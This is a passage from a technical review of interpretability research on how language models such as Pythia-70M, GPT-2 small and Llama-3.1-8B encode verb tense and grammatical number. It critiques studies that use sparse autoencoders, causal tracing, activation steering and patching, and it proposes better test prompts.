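A faithfulness score of 1 also doesn't mean that the set contains every useful feature. Faithfulness stayed above 1 from about 1,000 features until the last 1,000. The author suspects that the sets in this range contain the helpful features and leave out harmful ones. If the helpful features add 10 to the preference for past forms and the harmful ones subtract 4, the full model's preference is 6. A set with 60% of the helpful contributions and none of the harmful ones would also reach 6, giving a faithfulness of 1. The author mentions no prompts besides the ten pairs, so apparently chose and tested the features on the same sentences.

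The effects at each word suggest the route described earlier, from "was" in the early layers to "student" through attention in layer 3. The author suspects that the model has by then predicted that a verb comes next. Attention also has slight effects at the comma.

These are averages over all 32,768 features of an SAE. If one feature had an effect of 1 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.00003. The author acknowledges that averaging could hide a few strong features in the earlier attention layers. Blocking attention from "student" to "was" in one layer at a time, and then in several layers together, would show whether layer 3 is the main route.

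### Detectors for "was" and "is" in the first layer

With only about ten features, the model preferred present forms even more strongly than when every feature received "is" as input. The author traced this odd result to two features in the first MLP, one active on "was" and the other active on "is" and weakly on other forms of "be", including the abbreviation "'s". Adding a second "was" feature and a second "is" feature from the same layer eliminated the effect.

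A likely reason for the dips is that the later layers received a combination that never occurs in ordinary text, with one "was" detector on and its near-duplicate off. The author guesses that the paired features are highly correlated but did not check. The dips disappear with zero ablation, so they are a by-product of the method, but the author prefers resample ablation because zero ablation disturbed the model more and gave a messier curve. Attribution patching scores each feature on its own, so it can't predict the effect of having one feature on and its duplicate off.

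Neuronpedia lists another feature of the first MLP with the label 'occurrences of the word "was"'. It is active on 0.3% of tokens. Its weights are spread over the 512 coordinates of the MLP's output, with no more than 0.9% of the total on any one, so it doesn't correspond to a single neuron. The tokens whose scores it raises most are fragments such as "ome", "uality" and "kers", with no past-tense verb among the top ten, so it isn't an output-side unit either. If it makes "asked" more likely, it must do so through later layers.

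Such detectors are unsurprising because Pythia's first MLP receives only the embedding of the current token. The author describes them as a kind of additional embedding. Their presence is equally consistent with a general representation of past tense in later layers and with a rule about the word "was".

### Prompts in which "was" is not enough

The author concedes that detecting "was" would be enough to solve the whole task, and suggests adding a relative clause in the other tense. The four prompts in the table build on that idea, and each contains one "was" and one "is".

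| Prompt | Correct tense | Rule: follow the first auxiliary | Rule: follow the last auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the teacher was talking to the man who is visiting, the student | past | past | present |
| While the teacher is talking to the man who was visiting, the student | present | present | past |
| While the teacher who is visiting was talking, the student | past | present | past |
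| While the teacher who was visiting is talking, the student | present | past | present |

Detecting "was" doesn't help here, because all four prompts contain it. Each of the two rules about word order gets half of the prompts right. Both auxiliaries come before a word in "-ing", so being part of a progressive doesn't distinguish them. To get all four prompts right, the model has to use the tense of the clause that "while" introduces.

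A model that passed could still depend on the words "was" and "is". The next step would be to test it on a pair without auxiliaries, such as "While the teacher put the books away, the student" and "While the teacher puts the books away, the student". As in "She put", only the missing "-s" shows that the first is past.

Of the 1,000 features, the "was" detectors in the first layer should do nothing in the "put" sentences. If Pythia-70M represents past tense in general, the features at "student" in the later layers should be active in both sets of prompts, and patching them should change the model's prediction of the verb in both. If those later features are also irrelevant after "put", the original study traced how the model processes the word "was" rather than past tense in general. These predictions assume that Pythia-70M can handle the new prompts, which a researcher should check first.

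A date could serve as the cue instead of a verb, but dates also have a frequency problem, since some years are much more probable than others in either tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 12 templates such as "The mood was celebratory in", followed by a year, each with a version containing "is". In every model tested, the log-probabilities of both versions rose for years closer to the end of the training data and dropped sharply after it. It is therefore safer to compare "was" with "is" for the same year than to compare different years.

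### Fifty-five attention heads in GPT-2 small

In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, David Demitri Africa (2025) looked for the attention heads that determine verb forms in GPT-2 small. The study varied six properties of the prompt, including the subject's number, the tense, negation, and whether the sentence began with an extra word such as "Yesterday". This gave 64 kinds of prompt, with 100 examples of each.

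Africa ranked the 144 heads by how much patching each one changed the logit difference, then built a circuit by adding heads one at a time and keeping those that improved its accuracy. During this search, activations from other prompts replaced the output of every head outside the circuit. On the simplest prompts, a circuit of 12 heads had an accuracy of 0.65, close to the full model's 0.70. For past tense, the circuit had 55 heads but reached only 0.63, compared with 0.86 for the full model.

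The model chooses between two forms, so guessing would score 0.5. The full model beats that by 0.36 and the circuit by 0.13. The circuit therefore uses 38% of the heads to recover just over a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Africa reads the result as a sign of "moderately sized, specialized subnetworks", but these numbers are weak evidence of specialisation. Testing for it would require at least comparing the circuit with 55 random heads.

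The prompts are a more basic problem. The study's example of a past-tense prompt is the single word "Alice", with "walked" as the right answer and "walk" as the wrong one. Nothing in this prompt requires the past tense, since "Alice walks" would be just as good. Worse, "walk" is wrong after "Alice" in the present tense too, so the model can get the answer right without distinguishing past from present, by rejecting a plural verb after a singular subject.

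"Walked" is correct after any subject. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses this property of English in a task where a model rewrites past-tense sentences in the present. The model has to find the subject to choose between "walks" and "walk", because "walked" is the past tense of both. In Africa's prompt, the same property lets a model avoid that choice by using the past tense.

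The detailed results fit the view that "Alice" alone leaves the tense open. For regular past verbs after a singular name, adding an opening word raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.94 and the average logit difference from 0.44 to 3.44. For irregular verbs, accuracy rose from 0.70 to 1.00. GPT-2 small seems to predict the past tense well when the sentence indicates it.

It is less clear whether agreement explains the weak preference after "Alice". If it did, the preference for "walked" should shrink after a plural subject, where "walk" is also correct. The average logit difference for regular verbs did shrink after pronouns, from 1.40 in the singular to 0.10 in the plural, but after names it grew from 0.44 to 1.19. This comparison assumes that "walk" was still counted as the wrong answer after plural subjects.

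The figure of 0.86 appears to be an average over every kind of past-tense prompt. (The 16 kinds with a singular subject average 0.856.) Half of those are negated, like "Yesterday, Alice did not", where "did" carries the past tense and the correct next word is the untensed "walk". A circuit selected on this mixture has to produce "walked" after some prompts and avoid it after others.

One-word prompts are also a poor test of attention, because "Alice" has no earlier words to attend to, apart from a possible start-of-text marker. Africa acknowledges that the heads might merely attend to the first token or to a proper noun. The search also covered only attention heads, not MLPs, so it provides no evidence about which neurons carry tense.

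Prompts that determine the tense, such as "Yesterday, Alice" and "Every day, Alice", would be better and easy to write. Comparing "walked" with "walks" also rules out subject-verb agreement as a cue, because both forms suit a singular subject.

### Causal tracing in Llama-3.1-8B

A model more than 60 times the size of GPT-2 small is the subject of the most ambitious of these studies. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025), in *TenseLoC*, studied tense in Llama-3.1-8B in eight languages. Linear probes could read it from the main verb at every layer, which by itself locates nothing. To find the layers that the model uses, the researchers turned to causal tracing, which has three steps:

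1. Run a prompt normally and record the probability of the correct verb.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the words that carry tense, and run the prompt again.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations in one part of the network.

The result is

recovery = probability after restoring − probability with noise

If the noise lowers the probability of "ate" from 0.8 to 0.1 and restoring one layer's attention output raises it to 0.3, the recovery for that layer is 0.2. Across languages and tenses, recovery was highest for attention outputs around layer 16, halfway through the network. Recovery was smaller for the activations inside the MLPs, where it appeared around layer 15. Each test restored a layer together with its two neighbours, so the peak corresponds to a group of layers rather than a single one. The experiment used five prompts for each tense and language.

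### How much of the peak is copying?

A typical English prompt gives the sentence "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple." and then repeats it up to "she". The correct next word, "ate", already appears in the prompt after the same words. Language models are very good at continuing a repeated passage. Attention heads find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next, which works for any word, with or without a tense.

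The noise probably disrupts such copying too, because "ate" is one of the tense-bearing words. In the researchers' example, the noise changed the prediction from "ate" to "is". If the model had lost only the tense, the prediction would probably have been "eats". Because the verb changed too, the noise seems to have removed more than tense, and restoring layer 16 may bring back that other information.

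The Thai results raise the same suspicion. Thai verbs don't inflect for tense, and speakers indicate time with particles, adverbs and context. If recovery peaks around layer 16 in Thai too, the peak is unlikely to come from choosing a tensed verb form, though it might still reflect a more general representation of time. Retrieving a repeated word would produce a peak in any language.

Another version of the prompt comes closer to isolating tense. It has a past-tense sentence with "ate", the same sentence in the present tense with "eats", and then the past-tense sentence again up to "she". With noise on the verbs of the first and last sentences, the model's output changed from "ate" to "eats". Both words were available to copy, so this looks more like a change of tense. But without noise, the model could also have produced "ate" by matching "relaxed on the mat and she" with the earlier passage,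 and noise on "relaxed" would disrupt that match.

The published recovery figures can't be divided into a share for tense and a share for copying. To separate the two explanations, the prompt needs to be one where they predict different words. If the first sentence has "relaxes" and "eats" and the second has "relaxed", copying predicts "eats" and tense predicts "ate". Restoring layer 16 should raise the probability of whichever word its attention heads support. One could also follow the example with a different sentence and score it with many new verbs, as in the Pythia study.

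### Steering past tense in a multiple-choice test

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also looked for SAE features in layers 15 and 16 that would steer the model's choice of tense. They first used a published set of SAEs, but these reconstructed the activations so poorly that inserting them without any steering lowered accuracy on past-tense questions from 81% to 13%. They therefore trained their own SAEs, which left the scores almost unchanged when inserted.

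They shortlisted features that had large weights in a probe and directions similar to the embeddings of tense words. They then used 30 practice questions per tense to find the features and strengths that helped. A typical test question was "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with "barks", "barked" and "will bark" as options A, B and C. The model had to answer with a letter, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

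The largest reported gain was 11 percentage points, for both the present (from 39% to 50%) and the future (from 76% to 87%). The best gain for the past was 3 points. The table shows the results for all three tenses when the researchers scaled the features they had chosen for the past.

| Change to the "past" features | Past questions correct | Present questions correct | Future questions correct |
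|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 39% | 76% |
| Five times as strong, layer 15 | 84% | 36% | 85% |
| Five times as strong, layer 16 | 82% | 35% | 81% |
| Five times as strong, both layers | 80% | 36% | 84% |
| Switched off, both layers | 78% | 40% | 73% |

In every row with amplification, the "past" features improved scores for the future more than for the past. Switching them off lowered both scores by 3 points. All six features selected for the past were also selected for the future, which helps to explain these results and makes "past-tense features" too specific a name. The features may respond to something past and future have in common, such as a tense other than the present or an explicit time cue at the start of the sentence, or they may just make the model better at this kind of test.

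The researchers got a similar result when they transferred the features to German. Amplifying the past set in layer 15 raised accuracy by 5 points on both past and present questions.

Two features of the test make it hard to tell what it shows about verb inflection. The model picks a letter and never writes the verb, so a successful intervention might change how it weighs the options. The researchers also conclude that the steering effect persists without time adverbs, but they describe a test in which every question contains a time cue, so the model could answer by linking "yesterday" to "barked" without working out the tense.

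The SAE activations also grouped future sentences together much more clearly than past or present ones. Tumurchuluun and colleagues attribute this to "will", which is the same in every future sentence, while the past tense takes "-ed" or one of many irregular forms.

### Steering tense and aspect over whole sentences

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* avoids the multiple-choice format and lets the models write. It uses chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and steers both tense and aspect. For each value, such as past or progressive, the researchers computed a direction of length 1:

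*d* = *C*⁺*m* / |*C*⁺*m*|

For the past, *m* is the average activation of past-tense sentences, and *C*⁺ is a generalised inverse of their covariance matrix. It reduces the weight of directions in which past-tense sentences differ a lot among themselves. While the model writes, steering adds the direction to the residual stream of the latest token in one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

The number α sets the strength. Llama needed values between 5 and 25 and Qwen between 100 and 250, largely because Qwen's activations are bigger.

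The directions for tense and aspect are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 in one layer of Llama. The researchers take this as evidence that the models organise the two categories much as linguists do. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the study sums activations over each sentence's tokens. At the embedding layer, that sum depends only on which tokens the sentence contains. Probes already identified tense and aspect at that layer with F1 scores above 0.9, and the study's plots of neat clusters for Qwen come from it too. The clusters could reflect little more than the presence of "was", "will" and "-ing". Steering is a better test because the model has to produce the tense and aspect forms.

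The study's three tasks were to write any sentence, repeat a given sentence, and change a given sentence's tense or aspect. The prompts for the last two tasks included two examples. An output counted as a success if a probe classified it as having the target tense or aspect and it wasn't incomplete or repetitive.

With free sentences, tense steering succeeded in 94% of cases in Llama and 96% in Qwen. Aspect steering succeeded less often, in 66% of cases in Llama and 51% in Qwen. On the other two tasks, where the examples bias the model towards a different form, the best result was 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18%, for aspect in both models.

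The success rates for free sentences somewhat overstate how well the method works. In the other two tasks, the researchers excluded sentences that already had the target value, but they apparently didn't do so here. Every ordinary sentence has one of the three tenses, so if they steered each prompt towards all three, about a third of the attempts would have succeeded even if steering had no effect. The percentages also come from the best combination of layer and strength for each task. Even so, 94% is far above a third, so the directions clearly have a strong effect on tense.

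Steering often changed aspect along with tense, or tense along with aspect. On average, fewer than half of the attempts produced the target tense or aspect without changing the other property. Directions at right angles can still have overlapping effects, because later layers combine them in nonlinear ways. The researchers suspect that these side effects occurred because the steering was too strong.

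Steering could also change the topic. Without steering, Llama answered one prompt with "The sun is shining brightly in the sky." When steered towards the present tense, which that sentence already used, it wrote about a 25-year-old student at an American university. When steered towards the future, it wrote about going to buy milk. In the repetition task, "He has thought about this" became "He had not thought about anything else," which has the right tense but adds a negation. The average similarity between steered and unsteered outputs was 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for changing the form, so the examples in the prompt helped keep the content stable.

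The researchers also varied when they applied the steering, using a handful of sentences. These are the results for steering Llama towards the past tense when it had to repeat "It is snowing."

| Where the researchers added the direction | Output |
|---|---|
| Every verb token in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The generated word just before the verb ("It") | It was snowing. |
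| The first verb token that the model generated | It is snowing. |
| The latest token at every step | It was a day … |

Past tense behaved here as an output-side representation should. A single push at "It" was enough to change the verb's tense, but a push one word later was too late because the model had already written "is". Continuing to push at every step changed the rest of the sentence.

The same experiment would work on the Pythia prompts. A researcher could compute a past-tense direction from sentences with regular verbs and add it once, at the last word of "While the teacher is talking, the student". If the direction represents past tense, adding it should raise the probability of "sang" relative to "sings", as well as "asked" relative to "asks". If it only affects regular verbs, it represents the "-ed" ending instead.

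## Worked example: plural number in Pythia-70M

Researchers know more about how Pythia-70M handles number than about how it handles tense. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced plural number through the model, from the subject noun to the choice of verb form. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of every attention block and MLP, and on the embedding and unembedding matrices. They avoided the residual stream because it mixes the outputs of all earlier layers.

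Three of their sentence types come from the agreement benchmark. They wrote the fourth, with 200 pairs of longer sentences, with help from ChatGPT.

| Sentence type | Example | Verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Across a prepositional phrase | The dogs in the park | dogs |
| Across a relative clause | The dogs that the woman sees | dogs |
| Within a relative clause | The lawyers that the minister | minister |
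| Across a long relative clause | The birds that he's out in the woods looking for | birds |

### Scoring the choice of verb

A search based on "is" and "are" alone could turn up SAE features for the progressive, so Solinsky and Pakhomov used their full list of 367 verb pairs. For each pair they calculated

*r* = ln(P(singular form) / P(plural form))

which is the logit difference. If they had used plain probabilities, "is/are", "has/have" and "does/do" would have drowned out the other 364 pairs.

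Each pair also has a weight:

*w* = −1 / ln(P(singular form) + P(plural form))

A pair with a total probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.43, and one with a total of 0.0001 has a weight of 0.11. A pair that is a thousand times more probable therefore counts only about four times as much. The weights limit the noise from hundreds of improbable verbs, on which Pythia-70M often makes mistakes.

Two more factors reduce the score when an intervention changes something other than number. One shrinks a pair's contribution if the total probability of its two forms has changed. The other shrinks the whole score if the total probability of words outside the verb list has changed:

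score = (sum of *r* × *w* × pair penalty over all verbs) × non-verb penalty

A positive score means the model prefers singular verbs. The preference is typically 2 or 3 for an easy pair of sentences and closer to 0 when there is a distracting noun. The researchers chose this formula after seeing how various interventions changed the output, so they tuned it partly to the kind of effect they hoped to find.

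### Filtering the SAE features

The SAEs have far too many features to test them all, so the first filter keeps those whose activations differ between singular and plural sentences. The measure is Cliff's delta, which compares every plural activation with every singular one:

delta = share of comparisons where the plural is higher − share where the singular is higher

Suppose an SAE feature has activations of 2, 3 and 5 on three plural nouns, and 0, 0 and 2.5 on three singular ones. The plural is higher in eight of the nine comparisons and lower in one. Delta is the share that are higher minus the share that are lower, which here is 7/9, or 0.78. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept features with a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7. A few extreme values can inflate a mean difference, but not delta. However, delta ignores the size of the gap, so a tiny, consistent difference scores 1. It also doesn't measure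 whether the model uses a feature, and in Pythia-70M more SAE features marked plural nouns than affected the verb.

A gradient estimate then narrowed the list to the 100 most positive and 100 most negative features at each position. The researchers patched these between the two sentences of each pair, in both directions. The strength of a patch is the share of the difference between the sentences that it accounts for:

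singularising strength = (patched plural score − plural score) / (singular score − plural score)

pluralising strength = (patched singular score − singular score) / (plural score − singular score)

Suppose the score is 2 after "The dog in the park" and −2 after "The dogs in the park". Setting the feature to its singular value in the plural sentence raises the score from −2 to 0.4, so the singularising strength is 2.4 / 4, or 0.6. Setting the feature to its plural value in the singular sentence lowers the score from 2 to 1.2, so the pluralising strength is −0.8 / −4, or 0.2. A feature counted as important if either strength was above 0.2.

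The penalties in the score can distort these strengths. If a patch left every verb's *r* unchanged but disturbed the model enough to halve the score, −2 would become −1, and the strength would be 0.25 even though grammatical number had not changed. Many of the published pluralising strengths are below 0.1, so the distortion was evidently small there. Recalculating the others without the penalties would show whether the distortion matters for them.

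The researchers applied the same method to pairs of SAE features, patching the earlier feature and measuring the change in the later one's activation rather than in the verb score. They kept connections stronger than 0.2 and assembled them into circuits.

### From the noun to the verb

Each feature's label gives its location. For example, 0:mlp:134 is feature 134 in the SAE for the MLP of layer 0, the first layer. The prefix "we" stands for the embedding table and "wu" for the unembedding table.

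| SAE feature | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| we:97, we:1173 and others | subject noun | higher on plural nouns |
| 0:mlp:134 | subject noun | higher on plural nouns |
| 2:attn:1119 | word after the noun | higher after singular nouns, suppresses 4:attn:429 |
| 2:attn:4007 | word after the noun | higher after plural nouns, promotes 4:attn:429 |
| 4:attn:429 | last word | promotes plural verbs |
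| 5:attn:966 | last word | promotes plural verbs |
| wu:3016 | output | promotes singular verbs |
| wu:2871 | output | promotes plural verbs |

Pythia-70M encodes whether a noun is plural in the embedding and the first MLP, before it can use any context. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not test nouns like "sheep", which have the same form in the singular and plural. For these, the model would have to compute the number later in the circuit.

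Information about the noun's number reaches the last word by two routes. On the direct route, attention moves it there in one step. In sentences with a relative clause, swapping 0:mlp:134 at the noun moved 5:attn:966 at the last word 75% of the way from its plural value to its singular value. A single attention head in layer 5 accounted for more than half of this effect.

The indirect route goes through the word right after the noun, such as "that" or "in". A plural noun suppresses 2:attn:1119, which would otherwise suppress 4:attn:429, a component that promotes plural verbs. With a singular noun, 2:attn:1119 still suppresses 4:attn:429, so this route blocks plural verbs by default. The researchers found no routes that were longer or passed through any other word, even in the 11-token sentences.

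Pythia-1B also seems to use the word after the noun. Yao and colleagues measured how much each earlier word contributed to the effect of the main attention head they studied. In "The guard near the doctors", the preposition contributed almost nothing early in training but about half as much as the subject by the end, so the indirect route may develop late.

Within a relative clause, as in "The lawyers that the minister", the last word is the subject of the next verb, so the model doesn't need to carry number information forward from an earlier word. The model used some of the same output features here, along with others in layer 4 that it used only for this sentence type. Marks and colleagues found a similar division in their SAE circuits for Pythia-70M. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase overlapped a good deal, and both overlapped less with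 the circuit for agreement within a clause. However, the small 86-node circuit they examined in detail had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Solinsky and Pakhomov tested individual connections and report no faithfulness score for their circuits as a whole.

At the output, wu:3016 raises the scores of singular verbs such as "is", "includes" and "teaches". Unless something suppresses it, the model predicts a singular verb. A plural noun's largest effect is to suppress wu:3016, and a smaller effect is to raise the scores of plural verbs directly. The study did not establish what activates wu:3016. Finding out would require comparing prompts that call for a verb with prompts that don't.

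The plural output feature, wu:2871, also promotes plural verbs in languages other than English. Its 100 most strongly promoted tokens include Portuguese "são" and French "sont" (both "are") and Italian "hanno" ("have"). These words are spelled quite differently from "are" and "have", so the direction probably relates more to plural verbs than to any particular word form.

### When the wrong noun determines the verb

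The indirect route also explains some of the model's mistakes. In the long sentences, a plural main subject raises 4:attn:429 on every later word up to the verb. This is harmless in "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", where the next verb should be plural. But in "The lawyers that the minister", the plural "lawyers" also raises 4:attn:429 on "minister", where the next verb should be singular.

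Solinsky and Pakhomov tested this by removing 4:attn:429 from the last word of such sentences. The preference for singular verbs rose, and much of the distraction disappeared. This is good evidence because the test starts from a specific error and shows that removing the suspected cause reduces that error. The explanation also fits the direction of the errors, since the indirect route promotes plural verbs more effectively than singular ones, and a plural main subject distracts the model more than a singular one does.

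### A marked plural and a default singular

Linguists call a contrast privative if only one of its values has a mark and the other lacks it. In a binary scheme, both values have marks. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that number in Pythia-70M is privative, with the plural marked.

Their main evidence is that they found only plural features on the subject noun in three of the four sentence types. In the fourth, the long relative clause, they also found features that are higher on singular nouns. They then trained SAEs on the embedding tables of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b and repeated the search. They found only one singular feature, we:5548 in Llama, and it mattered only within a relative clause. Its strength was 0.32 in both directions.

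The table gives the singularising strength, then the pluralising strength, of the main plural feature in each model's embedding.

| Model and SAE feature | Across a prepositional phrase | Across a relative clause | Within a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, we:97 | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.74, 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b, we:533 | 0.47, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.26 | 1.10, 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, we:440 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.46, 0.69 | 0.88, 0.96 |

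In Pythia and Gemma, taking the plural value away from a plural noun had a much larger effect than giving it to a singular noun. The value of 1.10 means that the patched plural sentence favoured singular verbs even more than the singular sentence did. A threshold could explain why removing the plural value had the larger effect. Suppose a neuron's input is 0 on singular nouns and 10 on plural ones, and its activation is the amount by which the input exceeds 6, or 0 if it doesn't. Lowering the plural's input by 3 cuts the activation from 4 to 1, while raising the singular's input by 3 leaves the activation at 0.

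Llama shows the opposite pattern, with the pluralising effect larger in all three sentence types. The case for privative marking in Llama therefore depends almost entirely on the shortage of singular features. The replication also covers only the embeddings, so it shows how the larger models store number on nouns, but not whether they carry it to the verb by the same routes or default to a singular verb in the same way.

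Other researchers have found a singular default without using SAEs. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) split each prediction of an LSTM trained on Wikipedia into a part from particular words and a part from the constants in the network's gates, which are the same for every sentence. Using the constants alone, the network predicted the right verb for at least 98.8% of singular subjects followed by a prepositional phrase, but for at most 7% of plural ones. Without the constants, it was almost always right on plurals and much worse on singulars. The singular default was therefore built into the weights, and predicting a plural verb required information from the subject.

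In the LSTM's training text, the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular forms, so simple frequency was apparently not the cause. That count may overstate how often plural agreement occurred in the text, because the plural form of an English verb is usually also its infinitive.

The singular default also appears early in training. Yao and colleagues found that after 256 and 512 steps, Pythia-1B and all ten copies of Pythia-410M still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. Finlayson and colleagues tentatively suggested the opposite default, plural, for GPT-2.

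Solinsky and Pakhomov think the asymmetry comes from the models' training text. *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking* (2026) makes a similar suggestion about models trained on modified English, where singular nouns have no ending and plural nouns usually do. But Pythia's input doesn't show the ending on "dogs", so any influence from English must come mainly from how often singular and plural nouns occur and which words surround them.

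### Plurals for people and plurals for objects

Pythia-70M's embedding has no single plural feature. Eight of them passed the test for sentences with a relative clause, and the nouns with the highest activations differ in meaning:

- we:108 is highest on people and organisations, such as "women", "farmers" and "companies".
- we:1173 is highest mostly on objects, such as "lamps", "screws" and "wires".
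- we:365 is highest on words to do with art, religion and learning, such as "poems", "saints" and "textbooks".

The top nouns for we:108 include "men", "children" and "people", so it does not simply track the ending "-s". The patching results suggest that the model has a general plural, although the lists of top nouns could be read as showing only several separate ones. The subjects in the benchmark seem to be mostly people, yet the singularising strength of we:1173, the "objects" feature, was 0.53 across a relative clause, the same as that of we:108. Within a relative clause it was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for the "people" feature. The label "objects" describes the nouns on which we:1173 is highest, but the feature evidently responds to a much wider range of plurals.

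The strengths also show that these features overlap. The eight features' singularising strengths across a relative clause add up to 3.6, but would add up to about 1 if the features acted independently. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that many SAE directions are far from perpendicular, so changing one also changes part of what the others measure. They suspect that their SAEs split some features that belong together. In the first MLP, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 had nearly identical connections to everything later, as did two of the features that promote plural verbs.

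The larger models had only one to three important features per sentence type, and the same one was dominant throughout. The researchers see this as a sign that grammatical number becomes simpler to describe as models grow. The SAEs may be part of the reason. The larger models' SAEs had more features in total, but only seven or eight per dimension of the embedding vector. Pythia's had 16 per dimension if it was the same size as the study's other SAEs of that type, which would make it more likely to split one feature into several. Training SAEs of several sizes on the same embedding table would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

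A general plural feature could also form after the embedding, since the first MLP receives all the meaning-specific signals and could combine them. 0:mlp:134 is a plausible candidate because it affected agreement in every sentence type where the researchers report testing it. Patching it separately for people, animals, tools and abstract nouns would test this, as a general plural feature should have a similar effect on all of them.

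### Four misleading results

When Solinsky and Pakhomov set the SAE feature 4:mlp:961 to a high value on the last word of sentences with a relative clause, the model strongly and consistently favoured plural verbs. But when they recorded the feature's values without intervening, these followed the wrong noun. In "The dogs that the cat sees", the feature tracks "cat", although the next verb has to agree with "dogs". The model was therefore not using 4:mlp:961 for this agreement in normal use, even though the feature can affect the verb when researchers choose its value.

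Patching between minimal pairs protects against this mistake better than setting a value by hand does. If a feature hardly changes with the main subject's number, swapping its values between the two sentences has almost no effect. The Cliff's delta filter would remove such a feature even before patching.

Gradients caused the opposite problem by missing features that mattered. The researchers listed the 60 interventions with the largest gradient effects for each sentence type. For sentences like "The man in the park", the list included three plural features in the first MLP. Within a relative clause, the list included only one of the three, although full patching showed that the other two also had strong effects. In Gemma and Llama, the gradient filter missed important embedding features altogether, apparently because gradients shrink as they pass back to the earliest layers, so the researchers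 had to patch all 16,384 embedding features in Gemma and all 32,768 in Llama.

They did the same for Pythia's embedding and found nothing new, which is reassuring. But they did not repeat this check for the later layers of Pythia-70M, where they relied on the gradient filter. The filter could have missed singular features there.

The SAEs for queries and keys did not show how attention picks out the subject from several nouns. The researchers expected to find a query feature that selects subjects and a matching key feature that marks them. They chose the layer 5 head that carries number from the noun to the last word, and removed each of its 1,024 query features in turn. About 11.0% of these removals cut the connection's strength by more than half, compared with 11.6% for 1,024 random directions, so the features were no better than chance. The study still shows that attention moves number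 from the subject to the verb.

The usual measure of SAE quality did not reveal this problem. The SAEs for queries and keys reconstructed their vectors better than most of the other SAEs did. SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-70M with random weights also explained about as much of the variance as those trained on the finished model. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't mean that an SAE has found anything the model uses.

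### Whether SAEs favour a one-sided result

Standard SAEs don't allow negative activations, or at least discourage them. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as support for their conclusion. If the model marked the singular, they reason, the SAE would need a separate feature for it, and they found almost none. But an SAE can describe a two-sided contrast with a single feature. Suppose the model represents nouns like this:

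singular noun = *c* − *d*

plural noun = *c* + *d*

Here *c* is what the two forms share, and *d* is a direction for number. The representation is binary, since each form has its own value. An SAE could learn one feature for +*d* and another for −*d*. It could also treat *c* − *d* as the baseline for all nouns and add 2*d* for plurals:

plural noun = (*c* − *d*) + 2*d*

This rebuilds both vectors exactly and needs no singular feature. Since SAE training limits the number of active features, it should favour this description, which uses fewer. The average number of active features is lowest when the feature marks the rarer value, which for nouns in ordinary text is usually the plural. The SAE would then look privative even though the model is not.

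Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, identify the ban on negative activations as a general weakness of SAEs, because it can split a two-sided concept into separate features or lose one side of it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns about such splitting. Zhu and colleagues instead keep the activations with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. In one of their examples, a single feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

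They trained SAEs of this kind on several models, including Pythia-70M, so repeating the search for number with one would be straightforward. The test would need words that are not nouns as a third group:

| Scheme | Plural nouns | Singular nouns | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privative | high | about 0 | about 0 |
| Binary | positive | negative | about 0 |

Without the third group, the two schemes look the same, because in both of them plural nouns are simply higher than singular ones.

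The difference between singularising and pluralising strengths is less open to this objection. A patch moves the activations by the same amount in either direction, so any difference in effect comes from how the model responds. This is the better evidence for privative marking in Pythia and Gemma, but it counts against privative marking in Llama.

### What neurons add

Yao and colleagues made the comparison with other words, using neurons in Pythia-1B instead of SAE features. They measured the ten subject neurons in their circuit on 447 singular-plural noun pairs and 144 non-nouns, placing each word after "The". The table shows the average activations of three of these neurons, followed by those of three neurons that act just before the verb.

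| Neuron | Singular | Plural | Not a noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, 3793 (at the subject) | −0.10 | 3.31 | −0.11 |
| Layer 9, 5060 (at the subject) | −0.11 | 3.55 | −0.09 |
| Layer 12, 1535 (at the subject) | −0.08 | 2.87 | 0.01 |
| Layer 14, 1160 (before the verb) | −0.06 | 2.88 | not tested |
| Layer 14, 4146 (before the verb) | 1.67 | −0.05 | not tested |
| Layer 14, 6888 (before the verb) | 0.95 | −0.11 | not tested |

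The other seven subject neurons show the same pattern as the first three, as expected if the plural is privative. The nine-neuron group in Llama is also consistent with this, since without it the model treated a plural noun as singular.

But neurons are also limited on the negative side, because GELU never goes below about −0.17. No neuron can be strongly negative on singular nouns, so a binary scheme would need separate singular neurons. Yao and colleagues' circuit has no singular neurons at the subject, though they built it partly by hand and aimed for a small one. GELU also gives about −0.10 for inputs of both −0.25 and −1.5, so a neuron's inputs could be quite different for singular nouns and other words while its outputs are nearly the same.

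Just before the verb, however, singular and plural have separate neurons. Neuron 1160 is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", while neuron 4146 is active after singular subjects and promotes "is", "was" and "has". Pythia-70M likewise has both a singular and a plural output feature. In these two models, then, number may be privative on the noun but binary when the model predicts the verb.

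The circuit in Pythia-1B also contains five neurons that reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. Replacing the activations of all five with their averages raised that preference by about 25%. A search limited to neurons that help agreement would have missed them.

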